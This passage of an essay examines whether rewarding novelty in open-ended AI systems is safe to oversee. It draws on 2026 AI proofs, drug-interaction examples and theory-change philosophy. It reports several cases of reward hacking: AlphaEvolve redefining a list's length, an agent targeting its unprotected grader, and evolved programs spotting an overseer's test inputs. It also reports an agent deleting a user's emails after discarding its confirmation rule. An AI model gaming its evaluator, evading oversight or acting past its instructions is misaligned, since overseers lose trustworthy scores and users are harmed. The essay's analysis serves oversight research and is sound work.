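The Unique Games Conjecture is a harder case. It concerns maps where every region needs a colour and every border has a rule that matches each colour on one side with exactly one colour on the other. It is easy to find out whether all the rules can hold, by choosing a colour for one region, following the rules from border to border, and trying another colour if they clash. But Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that, with enough colours, telling a map where 99% of the rules can hold from one where at most 1% can is as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture, together with a version checked by the program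 Lean.

Proofs in this area often use an error-correcting code, which rewrites an answer as a longer string so that a checker can test it by reading only a few symbols. A standard example is the "long code". If there are three possible answers, the long code for answer 2 lists the second digit of each three-digit binary string from 000 to 111, which gives 00110011. A noise test picks one of the binary strings, flips each digit with a small probability, and compares the code's entries for the original and the flipped string. If the chance of a flip is 5%, the entries for a correctly encoded answer disagree 5% of the time, because only the second digit matters. Codes that mix several answers tend to disagree more often, so the test can detect them.

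The AI proof uses a different code. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years trying to prove the conjecture. Moshkovitz described "a completely new bizarre code" with a noise test and a "crazy recursive construction", and noted that it was neither the long code nor the short code, a known alternative. She wrote these first impressions the evening the proof came out, when hardly anyone had understood it. But she knew the existing codes well, so her judgement that this one was unfamiliar deserves weight.

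In November a publicly available model produced the main ideas for another long-sought result. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. If the links from A to B, B to C and A to C have lengths 1, 2 and 3, the tree uses the first two and has a total length of 3. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), shows how to find the tree in time proportional to the size of the network, without using random choices. Algorithms that use random choices were already this fast, and the best method without them was only very slightly slower. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the researchers as saying that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers checked, simplified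 and clarified the result.

An important proof doesn't need an unfamiliar method, though. The day before Aaronson's post, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture about two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a square table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants are quick to compute even for large tables, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a permanent grows faster than any power of the table's size. On a first reading, Aaronson thought both proofs used a similar and difficult compression step, then finished with diagonalization, a nineteenth-century technique. Neither used Geometric Complexity Theory, an elaborate programme that mathematicians had developed partly to answer a question these proofs settle. The resemblance between the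 proofs recalls the overlapping inventions in KOMBINE, although human mathematicians often arrive at similar proofs too.

### A new space, or a better search?

Whether the new code counts as transformation depends on how we describe the space it came from. Describing the space as everything Lean's logical rules allow is too broad to be useful. Those rules were fixed in advance and Lean checked the proof against them, so the AI would count as exploring. But Bolyai and Lobachevsky would count as exploring too, because Lean can also check theorems of non-Euclidean geometry.

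A narrower description of the space might be "hardness proofs that use known codes". The AI proof falls outside that space, but so does some human work published about three weeks earlier. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on September 11 and hurried to publish with two other researchers. Three days later they posted a 95-page proof of the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, a weaker related conjecture. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026), an article in Chinese, says that this proof also relied on a newly constructed error-correcting code. Specialists were already building new codes, so the AI used an approach that the field recognized, even if the result looked alien.

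The code seems to fit best in Taylor's middle category, expansive novelty. It is a new kind of object, but existing concepts such as code, noise test and recursion are enough to describe it. It is not yet transformation by Franceschelli and Musolesi's standard. But it weakens their reason for expecting no transformation, because training on human text did not keep the model close to constructions people already used.

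Surprise can also come from an observer's mistake about what is possible within a space. Quanta Magazine reports another case from 2026, in which AI found an object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. The paper now appears to be mistaken. No rule of mathematics changed, so this was exploration, but it would have felt like Boden's deepest kind of surprise to anyone who trusted the paper.

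It may take years to find out how much the new code matters. Boden's point about Karl Sims's images, that a style has to last long enough for people to explore it, also applies here. If theorists use the code to solve other problems, it could become the start of a conceptual space. But it could also turn out to be unnecessary, since Moshkovitz still suspects that there is a proof using a more natural code. Proofs have been replaced this way before. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Lance Fortnow recalls that he had given up trying to fully understand the original proof of the PCP theorem, another central result about checking answers, before Irit Dinur found a better one.

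People also chose the questions. The results listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) include work on multiplying matrices, colouring the plane and Borsuk's conjecture, all established problems. In August 2026, before these results appeared, The Algorithmic Bridge quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI saying that the company's model Astra "isn’t building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". The autumn proofs show that AI can answer very hard questions in unfamiliar ways, but they are not evidence that it can find the questions worth asking.

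### Familiar ideas in everyday research

Other research tasks give a system much less guidance about what counts as success. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on tasks its staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch tested newer models in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

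GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65% in these tests, also produced the main ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm, so a difference between models cannot explain the contrast. One likely reason is that theorists had known for decades exactly what the algorithm would have to achieve, so they could recognize a solution however strange it looked. A research plan has no such test, and a familiar plan is an easy way to produce something acceptable.

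The two results also come from different kinds of evidence. Khanna and colleagues ran the model at its highest effort settings and published a success, and people rarely publish failed attempts. Epoch chose the tasks before grading what the models produced. Epoch's results are a better guide to what a model usually does, while the theorems show what it can do at its best. A designer who wants steady novelty from an open-ended system needs to know both.

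Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a problem for methods such as OMNI, which use a language model to judge what is interesting. A judge with the same preference may reward a system for repeating familiar ideas and pass over better ones from elsewhere.

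## Is it safe to reward exploration and recombination?

Most of what current systems produce is exploration or recombination, so a designer who could reward both safely would lose little for now by not rewarding transformation. The argument for rewarding them is that people already know the parts, have seen how those parts behave, and have the vocabulary to judge the result. An engineer reviewing a bridge design made from standard beams can look up each beam, run the usual load calculations and ask colleagues what went wrong on similar bridges.

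AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, provides some evidence for this view. A language model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores them, and the model then rewrites the best ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system was tried on 67 problems and excels at finding "the right combination of standard ideas". One problem was to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. In a four-dimensional version, AlphaEvolve's answer turned out to be close to a published one, and the mathematicians could check the proof by hand. In three dimensions, other AI tools wrote a proof and translated it into a form that Lean could verify.

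Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that people can learn from AlphaGo's strategies largely because people invented the game. But familiar rules and parts don't guarantee a safe result.

### Safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Sildenafil (Viagra) and nitrates, which relieve the chest pain of angina, are both ordinary medicines. Nitrates widen blood vessels by raising the level of nitric oxide in the body, and sildenafil strengthens the effect of nitric oxide. Medsafe's *Viagra Reminder* (2001), a notice from New Zealand's medicines regulator, warns that taking the two together can cause a life-threatening fall in blood pressure. A pharmacist who knows how both drugs work can predict this, but a reviewer who only checked that each drug was safe would approve the combination.

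Checking pairs is not enough either. I.M. Matters (2013), a publication for doctors, reports on a study of 487,372 people in the UK who took drugs for high blood pressure. Acute kidney injury was no more common in people who combined an anti-inflammatory painkiller with either a diuretic or a drug of one of two related types, ACE inhibitors and ARBs. In people who took all three, the rate was 31% higher. The more recent *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors* used Japanese medical claims and found that the rate with all three was about twice the rate with the two blood-pressure drugs alone. Both studies are observational, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the effect.

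*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that AI agents can combine in the same way. Suppose one agent can read customers' records, another can send emails, and leaking the records takes both abilities. Neither agent can cause a leak alone, but together they can. An overseer might look for such dangers by drawing arrows from each ability to the abilities it leads to. If every arrow starts from a single ability, the diagram will miss this leak:

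1. Suppose the diagram shows the two agents together reaching a forbidden ability.
2. Following the arrows backwards from that ability leads to one starting ability.
3. One of the agents has that starting ability, so it could have followed the same arrows alone.

Two agents that are each safe can form an unsafe team when a step needs two abilities at once, although the diagram implies they can't. Approving the parts therefore can't replace examining the whole. Plenty of safe parts remain safe together, and the theorem doesn't establish how often combining them makes them unsafe.

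### What past experience leaves out

A widely used combination can cause harm that nobody has noticed. Doctors commonly prescribe the antibiotic ceftriaxone to hospital patients who are also taking lansoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid. *Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death* (Bai, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023) examined the records of 31,152 patients in 13 Canadian hospitals who received ceftriaxone along with lansoprazole or another drug of its type. Among those on lansoprazole, 3.4% had a cardiac arrest or a dangerous heart rhythm, compared with 1.2% of those on the other drugs.

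The lansoprazole patients were older and sicker on average. After adjusting for this, the researchers still found a difference of 1.7 percentage points, or about one extra case for every 59 patients. If the combination caused the extra cases, hospitals had used it for years without recognizing the danger, perhaps because a cardiac arrest is not surprising in an elderly patient with a serious infection. Bai and colleagues looked for this effect because an earlier study of 380,000 patients had linked the two drugs to a change in the heart's electrical activity.

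Optimization makes past experience even less reliable. Suppose one design in 10,000 exploits a flaw in a scoring formula and outscores every design that doesn't. An engineer who tries ten designs has a 0.1% chance of encountering the flaw and will probably conclude that the formula works. A search that tries 100,000 designs has a better than 99.99% chance of finding at least one that exploits the flaw, and it will then select that design because it scores higher.

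Searching a known space can also speed up the discovery of harms that people already understand. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how a drug company, preparing a talk on misuse for an arms control conference, set its software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours the software had generated 40,000, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They included a nerve agent and new molecules that appeared even more toxic, though nobody made any of them.

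The company's chemists had all the concepts they needed to see this risk, but they wrote that "the thought had never previously struck us". A shared vocabulary helps reviewers only if they think to ask about the risk. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objects that the world already has enough chemical weapons without AI's help. This is a reason to doubt that the software created a new kind of threat, but it could still help someone find poisons faster.

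### Reward hacking with familiar parts

Reward hacking often requires no unfamiliar ideas. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that might learn to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 real cases of evolutionary algorithms that surprised the people running them. In 1994 Karl Sims, whose image-breeding program was discussed earlier, rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement, but they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over.

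A later researcher, Krcah, wanted creatures that jumped, and rewarded the maximum height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move at all. Krcah then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole. They toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air. Some scored almost ten times as high as earlier creatures, still without jumping.

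In another of the stories, self-copying programs evolved to get around an overseer's test. Charles Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy faster, so his system tested every mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying whenever they received them. When Ofria varied the inputs, programs evolved that used the faster method only some of the time, so a fraction of them passed the test by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking each family's copying rate in the main environment.

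Newer systems have the same weakness. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and found that reward hacking was common. One mathematician reported that the system had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". Such a list would let a program return five items and report a length of 500. Programmers often define new types, so the parts of this hack were familiar, but an evaluator that relies on the reported length would give the program a very high score.

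Agents that can reach their own evaluator can game it more directly. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a system that improves the code directing an AI agent's work. When the researchers deliberately removed the protections around the grading program, the agent immediately targeted that program, and the reported scores were 100% on every measure.

Evolutionary search can then spread a hack. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents, so later generations inherit the hack. But repeated selection for high scores doesn't always make hacking more frequent. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents rewrote their own code over many generations. The researchers then asked them to speed up small programs used in training AI models, and checked whether the gains survived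 in real training runs. The original agent hacked the speed measurement in 21 of 38 cases (55%), and a late descendant did so in 12 (32%). This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the later rate is still high.

### The designer's rules and the real ones

In the earlier maze example, robot R passed through a wall because of a fault in the simulator. R broke a rule of the maze as its designer understood it, but not any rule the code enforced. Using a simulator's bug is therefore exploration if the space is described by the code's rules, and transformation if it is described by the rules the designer assumed.

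Lehman and colleagues report a real case much like R. In the video game NERO, players train robots and can build walls to teach them to go around obstacles. During the game's development, a little-known bug in the physics simulator allowed the robots to evolve a wiggle that carried them over the walls.

In 1997 a researcher named Feldt used evolution to design a system for stopping aircraft that land on a carrier. Designs scored better if they put less force on the aircraft and pilot, and designs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. The simulator could store numbers only up to a certain size, and anything larger rolled over to zero. If the limit were 255, for example, the simulator would record a force of 256 as 0. The winning designs would have been disastrous on a real aircraft, because they applied so much force that the simulator sometimes recorded none.

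*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a task in which an AI had to write a fast program for finding an eigenvector, a direction that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. The program passed the benchmark, and its method was valid in exact arithmetic, but a stricter checker tried 4,083 matrices and found one that broke it. The numbers in that matrix were so large that neighboring values the computer could store were about 67 million apart, so rounding erased a necessary correction of roughly 0.1. The paper calls this reward hacking, although an honest programmer could have made the same mistake and received the same benchmark score.

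These cases also weaken the claim that designers and reviewers share a vocabulary with the system. "Wall", "force" and "length" are everyday words, but the code defined each one slightly differently from what people had in mind. A designer who means to reward only exploration will also reward breaking the assumed rules wherever the code doesn't enforce them.

### More combinations than anyone can read

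Even if a reviewer could recognize every dangerous combination on sight, there may be too many to look at. From 1,000 known parts, a system can choose

1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs

and

1,000 × 999 × 998 ÷ 6 = 166,167,000 triples.

Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes for each combination and works 1,800 hours a year. That is 10,800 combinations a year.

| Combinations | Number | Time for 1 reviewer | Time for 100 reviewers |
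|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 499,500 | 46 years | Under 6 months |
| Triples | 166,167,000 | About 15,400 years | 154 years |

An open-ended system makes this worse by turning its own artifacts into parts. Adding one part to the 1,000 creates 1,000 new pairs and 499,500 new triples. Random checks don't help much when danger is rare. If 100 of the original triples were dangerous, a reviewer who checked 10,800 of them at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding any.

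Reviewers can save time by making rules about whole classes. Medsafe's warning covers every form of nitrate, including tablets, sprays, patches and recreational amyl nitrate, so nobody has to study each one with sildenafil. This works because all nitrates act the same way. Ceftriaxone is a harder case, because the earlier study found the heart effect with lansoprazole but not with other drugs of the same type. A single rule for that type would either rule out safer alternatives or allow the harmful pair.

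The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve already had too little time to read the programs it produced. They ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months, about 209 per person, and a single program could exceed 1,000 lines. They mostly relied on score charts, pictures of the results and short AI-written summaries instead of reading the programs. One said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Ecoffet and colleagues also warn that a search guided by human choices can be "intractably expensive".

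A reviewer's memory is also limited. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone who reads ever more complex Wikipedia articles and eventually starts to forget the earlier ones. A reader who no longer remembers what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule. A reviewer with too much to review can lose the shared vocabulary in the same way. Slowing the system down would help, but it would also mean fewer discoveries.

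### Where the case for yes holds

Rewarding exploration and recombination is safest when a reliable program can check everything that matters about an artifact before anyone uses it. Reviewers then have to understand the checker but not every artifact. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives a geometric example in which a program proposes circle centres and a fixed checker calculates the radius they allow. If the checker is correct, the program can use any method, because a bad one only results in a low score.

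*Agent-as-a-Verifier* showed how rounding can mislead a checker. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) shows one way to prevent this. The researchers wanted to prove that the work of multiplying large matrices can grow more slowly with their size than earlier results had shown. AlphaEvolve searched with ordinary rounded numbers. The researchers then converted its final solution to exact fractions and recalculated the result, replacing each logarithm with a fraction that erred on the safe side. A solution that depended on rounding errors would have failed this check.

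Someone still has to choose the right thing to check. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a formula that measures progress in smoothing out a sharp point on a geometric shape. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve found formulas that exploited a clue in the data about how many steps had already happened, so they tracked time and revealed little about the shape.

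Many fields have no such checker. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that a reliable evaluator gives strong grounds for accepting a proof or an algorithm, but only in domains that have one. No program can yet certify, for example, that a combination of three drugs is safe for every patient. Without a checker, rewarding recombination is still reasonable if people can review all the output and mistakes are easy to undo, as with jokes or video game levels.

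A checker has to test for harm as well as correctness. An arrangement of circles hurts nobody, and a poor one only wastes some computing time. But a perfectly accurate toxicity test would only have made the drug company's list of 40,000 molecules more dangerous.

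## Does changing the space of possibilities create new problems for oversight?

Overseers can already struggle to keep up with recombination, so treating transformation differently is justified only if it creates a problem that recombination doesn't, or makes a shared problem much worse. There are four main arguments that it does. Old rules may not apply to new concepts. Standards of judgement may change along with the ideas being judged. A change to a basic assumption may call into question everything that depends on it. And a safety judgement made today may not cover what the system produces later.

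### Rules written in old concepts

Designers state a system's goals and limits in terms of the things they believe exist. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers what happens when a system replaces the model of the world in which its goal is defined. Suppose programmers want an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and they define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, the goal no longer has an obvious meaning.

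The programmers could avoid the problem by rewarding a thermometer reading, which stays the same whichever model the agent uses. But de Blanc objects that a reward signal only stands in for the change people want, and the agent may try to manipulate it. For example, it could warm the thermometer without warming the room.

De Blanc prefers to translate the goal into the new model. In a small test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A program looks for the translation that lets each model predict the other's behaviour as closely as possible, and the table shows the best one it found. The last column adds an invented ban on old square 3, where there might be a hole in the floor.

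| New square | Treated as old square | Value under the agent's goal | Strength of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | About ½ |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal carries over correctly because the right-hand end looks the same in both models, but the ban carries over badly because the middle squares all look alike. If the hole is in new square 3, the ban applies at only half its proper strength there but at full strength in square 4, which is safe. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

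An overseer may not notice that a rule's meaning has changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, the word "planet" covered the Sun but not the Earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and the Earth but not the Sun in Copernicus's. After that change, a filter that blocked any plan to steer a comet into a planet would stop protecting the Sun and start protecting the Earth, without reporting an error.

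Some concepts do carry over reliably from one model to another. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove this for concepts that meet two conditions, using the temperature of a gas at equilibrium as an example. First, the temperature can be worked out from either of two widely separated portions of the gas. Second, once the temperature is known, the details of one portion reveal nothing more about the other. Suppose a second model uses completely different concepts but makes the same predictions about both portions and accounts for everything they have in common. The temperature is one of those things, so the second model must contain enough information to calculate it.

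De Blanc's agent could therefore keep its goal after adopting the quantum model, if that model meets the theorem's conditions. But the theorem shows only that a translation exists, and somebody still has to find it. The theorem also covers only observations that both models predict identically, while a successful new theory usually makes some different predictions. Wentworth and Lorell note that a concept meeting both conditions does not always exist, and it is not obvious that "harm" or "consent" would meet them.

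Old rules can also fail when nobody has introduced a new concept. A filter that lists known nerve agents will miss a new molecule that poisons people in the same way, and AlphaEvolve got around a check on length by defining a new type of list. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives another example in episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022). A system is rewarded for pictures of happy people, and in training every smiling face has the word "happy" printed on it. The system then learns to print "happy" over a miserable face, and its designers have to decide whether they were rewarding the smile or the word. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "model splintering" for concepts shifting like this as the world changes.

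Armstrong puts these cases on a continuum, from asking whether a repainted car is still a car to replacing a whole picture of reality. The question about the car has one obvious answer, but further along the continuum an old concept may have several successors. The everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel, and on a humid day the room with the lower temperature can feel warmer. Transformation is more likely than recombination to leave a rule with several successors or none, but the difference is one of degree.

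### Standards that change with the theory

An overseer who understands a new idea still needs a standard to judge it by. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists learn standards together with theories and methods, and he called the combination a paradigm. When a field's paradigm changes, its standards for a good answer may change too.

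Gravity is one of Kuhn's examples. In the seventeenth century, leading scientists wanted explanations in which particles of matter pushed on one another. In Newton's theory, bodies attracted each other at a distance, with no mechanism. This was a serious fault by the standard of the time, and many people rejected the theory because of it. But scientists couldn't do without Newton's physics, and by the middle of the eighteenth century nearly all of them accepted attraction as a basic property of matter. Kuhn denies that this change raised or lowered the standard. In the twentieth century Einstein explained gravity, which brought physics closer to the older standard.

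An overseer in 1700 would have had to either keep the old standard and reject an extremely successful theory, or adopt the new one and judge the theory by a standard it had helped to create. Kuhn says that debates between paradigms are always partly circular in this way, because each side uses its own paradigm to defend that paradigm. An AI that proposed a new framework and new criteria for judging it would put its overseers in the same position.

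Kuhn called such paradigms incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. The word comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. We can still compare the two lengths, since the diagonal is about 41% longer, and Kuhn insisted that people can compare incommensurable theories too. Scientists on both sides care about accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness, but they can disagree about how much each one matters, and Kuhn thought there was "no neutral algorithm for theory-choice" that would settle the disagreement.

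Some critics think that even this goes too far. *Incommensurability* (Sankey, 2006) describes two influential objections. Donald Davidson pointed out that Kuhn explains supposedly untranslatable theories very well in modern language. Israel Scheffler argued that two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. For example, Joseph Priestley called a certain gas "dephlogisticated air" and Antoine Lavoisier called it oxygen, but both could see that a mouse lived longer in a jar of it than in a jar of ordinary air. Sankey thinks neither objection succeeds completely, because people can understand a language they can't translate, and sometimes a term's reference changes too, as happened with "planet".

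Observable outcomes may matter more to an overseer than the philosophy of theory change. Kuhn accepted that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution still share their everyday world and most of their language. Death, injury and theft belong to that shared world, so a new theory of chemistry doesn't change whether a mouse died. Changing standards cause more trouble when a harm is delayed or invisible, because overseers then need a theory to decide what counts as evidence of it.

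Recombination can also cause disputes over standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kuhn later found the same kind of incommensurability between neighbouring specialties in the same period. A result that combines ideas from distant fields, like OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, may therefore need judges from each field. Those judges already exist, whereas a new framework may have no experienced judge except the system that proposed it. This makes overseeing a new framework almost a different kind of problem from overseeing a recombination.

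### What rests on the old assumption

Replacing a basic assumption can also undo old judgements. Chemists once believed that every metal was a compound of an earth and phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped during burning. Kuhn describes how reclassifying metals as elements helped to produce new theories of combustion and acidity, and how these changes soon spread through all of chemistry. An overseer who had approved a hundred processes based on the old theory would have had to reconsider them all.

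How many of them would actually change is another matter. Schapiro and colleagues, who count the rules that depend on each assumption, use the momentum of a moving body as an example. In Newton's physics it is

p = mv,

where m is the body's mass and v its speed. Einstein dropped the assumption that time runs at the same rate for everyone, and the formula became

p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. The rule depends on the assumption, so it had to change. The table shows how much difference the change makes.

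| Moving body | Speed | Einstein's momentum divided by Newton's |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 metres per second | 1.000000000000005 |
| The Earth in its orbit | 30 kilometres per second | 1.000000005 |
| Fast particle | 60% of the speed of light | 1.25 |
| Very fast particle | 99% of the speed of light | 7.09 |

Engineers can still use Newton's physics to design crash barriers because it survives as a special case of Einstein's that is accurate at low speeds. Euclid's geometry similarly remains accurate for small areas of a curved surface. On a globe, the angles of a triangle that covers an eighth of the surface add up to 270 degrees. But in a triangular field of one square kilometre, the Earth's curvature adds only about 1.4 millionths of a degree to the usual 180, so a surveyor can safely ignore it.

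Kuhn disputes that Einstein's theory contains Newton's. The equations match at low speeds, but the word "mass" has changed meaning, since Newtonian mass is conserved while Einsteinian mass can turn into energy. Even so, Kuhn agrees that relativity explains why Newton's laws seemed to work, and that it justifies drivers in acting as though they lived in a Newtonian universe. This kind of justification is enough for most safety rules, which only have to give the right verdict, even if they don't describe reality at the deepest level.

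An overseer should worry more about Kuhn's further point that people can identify the special case only with hindsight, using the newer theory as a guide. Before Einstein, an engineer could not have known that p = mv would fail near the speed of light. An open-ended system's most valuable discoveries may also lie where the old theory fails, since it already gives good answers elsewhere. An overseer who used Newton's formula for the fastest particle in the table would underestimate its momentum by a factor of seven.

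Recombination can also reopen old approvals. Doctors had prescribed nitrates for more than a century when sildenafil went on sale, and taking both drugs together was dangerous, even though no principle of pharmacology had changed. Transformation usually requires more rechecking, because a new assumption can affect far more approvals at once. But the rechecking isn't always harder. If someone has recorded which rules depend on which assumptions, overseers can use that record to find what to recheck, whereas a harmful interaction could occur between any two parts.

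### Safety judgements that go out of date

An overseer's approval may be correct on the day and still fail to cover what comes next. Sheth and colleagues write R_t(A) for the harm that an overseer at time t expects from a future artifact A, and ε for the highest acceptable level. They say that safety certification fails if the system will produce some artifact A′ and a later one A* such that

R_t(A′) ≤ ε and R_t(A*) > ε.

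Suppose ε is 0.05. In January, an overseer estimates a risk of 0.01 from the system's next artifact, which is acceptable, and 0.20 from an artifact due in December, which is not. The condition holds, so approving the system based on its next artifact would be a mistake.

However, the same overseer makes both estimates in January, and so already expects the December danger and has eleven months to stop or restrict the system. The condition misses a worse case, where the overseer's estimate for December is also low but the harm is real.

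| Case | January estimate for the next artifact | January estimate for the December artifact | Actual expected harm in December | Does the condition detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen danger | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Yes |
| False alarm | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 | Yes, wrongly |
| Hidden danger | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | No |

Sheth and colleagues also give a condition for artifacts that stop matching human values, and it has the same gap because it uses one observer's model for both artifacts. A partial repair would be to compare estimates from different dates. If s is a later date, when the overseer has learned more, a hidden danger has come to light when

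R_t(A*) ≤ ε but R_s(A*) > ε.

This helps only if the overseer learns about the harm before it becomes permanent. The definition of open-endedness doesn't guarantee that, because it only requires the observer to get better at predicting artifacts. Someone can predict exactly how a machine will operate without knowing that it causes cancer.

The early users of X-rays were in roughly this position. Kuhn treats the discovery of X-rays in 1895 as a small revolution for physicists who worked on radiation, although astronomers could accept it as a mere addition to knowledge. Nobody then could have reasoned about damage to DNA, and some people who worked with X-rays developed cancer years later. The doctors who gave ceftriaxone with lansoprazole also seem to have overlooked a danger, but they already knew about dangerous heart rhythms and could have searched their records for them. With X-rays, existing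 concepts helped only after the harm was done, when doctors could recognize a tumour without knowing how radiation had caused it.

Training can't easily remove a hidden danger of this kind. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that developers cannot make a training objective depend directly on something hidden from them. In its example, an AI flies a drone while a person watches the same camera and laser-scanner feeds, but the AI may be much better at judging an object's size and distance. The person can at least ask how far away the object is because they already understand distance, whereas someone with no concept of radiation damage wouldn't know what to ask.

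Approvals can also go out of date for ordinary reasons. Sheth and colleagues describe an AI agent, built with the software OpenClaw, that had instructions to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, it discarded that instruction and began deleting its user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. Deleting emails is a familiar action. Transformation differs from such cases because it can cause a harm that the overseer has no concept for. Many transformations cause no such harm, but when one does, checking the system more often against the same list of risks won't help.

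### Harmless changes and supervised searches

Many transformations of conceptual spaces have been harmless. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* observes that new conceptual spaces usually exist alongside the old ones. Painters kept producing figurative art after abstract painting was invented, and Euclid's geometry is still the most widely studied. The geometry that Bolyai and Lobachevsky published added an alternative and left Euclid's proofs valid. Taking sildenafil with a nitrate, on the other hand, can kill even though it breaks no rule of chemistry. The danger depends much more on what an artifact can do in the world than on whether it changed a conceptual space.

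This is a good reason not to ban transformation everywhere, but in these examples people developed and adopted the changes over decades, with time to notice problems and turn back. An open-ended system could propose a new set of rules every hour, and its users could start relying on one before anyone had studied it.

Overseers can also supervise the changes themselves. If transformation is a search through sets of rules, as Wiggins argued, overseers can restrict that search like any other. They can decide which rules the system may change, require approval for each proposed change and keep a record. For example, the six ways of linking four carbon atoms give 64 possible conceptual spaces. If the square with both diagonals were explosive, an overseer could rule out the 32 spaces that allow it before the system searched any of them.

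The carbon example is easy because someone has listed all six skeletons and knows which one is dangerous. In most fields, the overseer sees the proposed rules but not everything they permit. Approving a new rule then means approving many artifacts that nobody has looked at, although approving one new part for recombination has a similar effect. Reviewing proposed rules also fails if the change never appears as a written rule. For example, the Sussex oscillator became a radio without any change to a written rule.

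The table compares recombination and transformation on the four points. The two seem to differ in kind, rather than degree, only where overseers have no concept or standard of their own to rely on.

| Problem for the overseer | Recombination | Transformation | Kind or degree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules may not apply | They usually do, but a familiar word such as "length" can acquire a new meaning | They may have several possible meanings, or none | Degree, unless an old concept has no successor |
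| Standards may change | Each specialty involved usually has its own standards and judges | The standards may be part of the dispute, with no experienced judges | Close to kind for the merit of an idea, mostly degree for harm |
| Old approvals may need rechecking | A new part can interact badly with approved ones | Everything that rests on the changed assumption is in question, though much of it may survive as a special case | Degree |
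| Today's safety judgement may not last | Overseers may fail to look for a harm they already understand | Overseers may also have no concept of the harm | Degree if they can conceive of the harm, kind if they can't |

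## Can overseers check an idea they lacked the concepts for?

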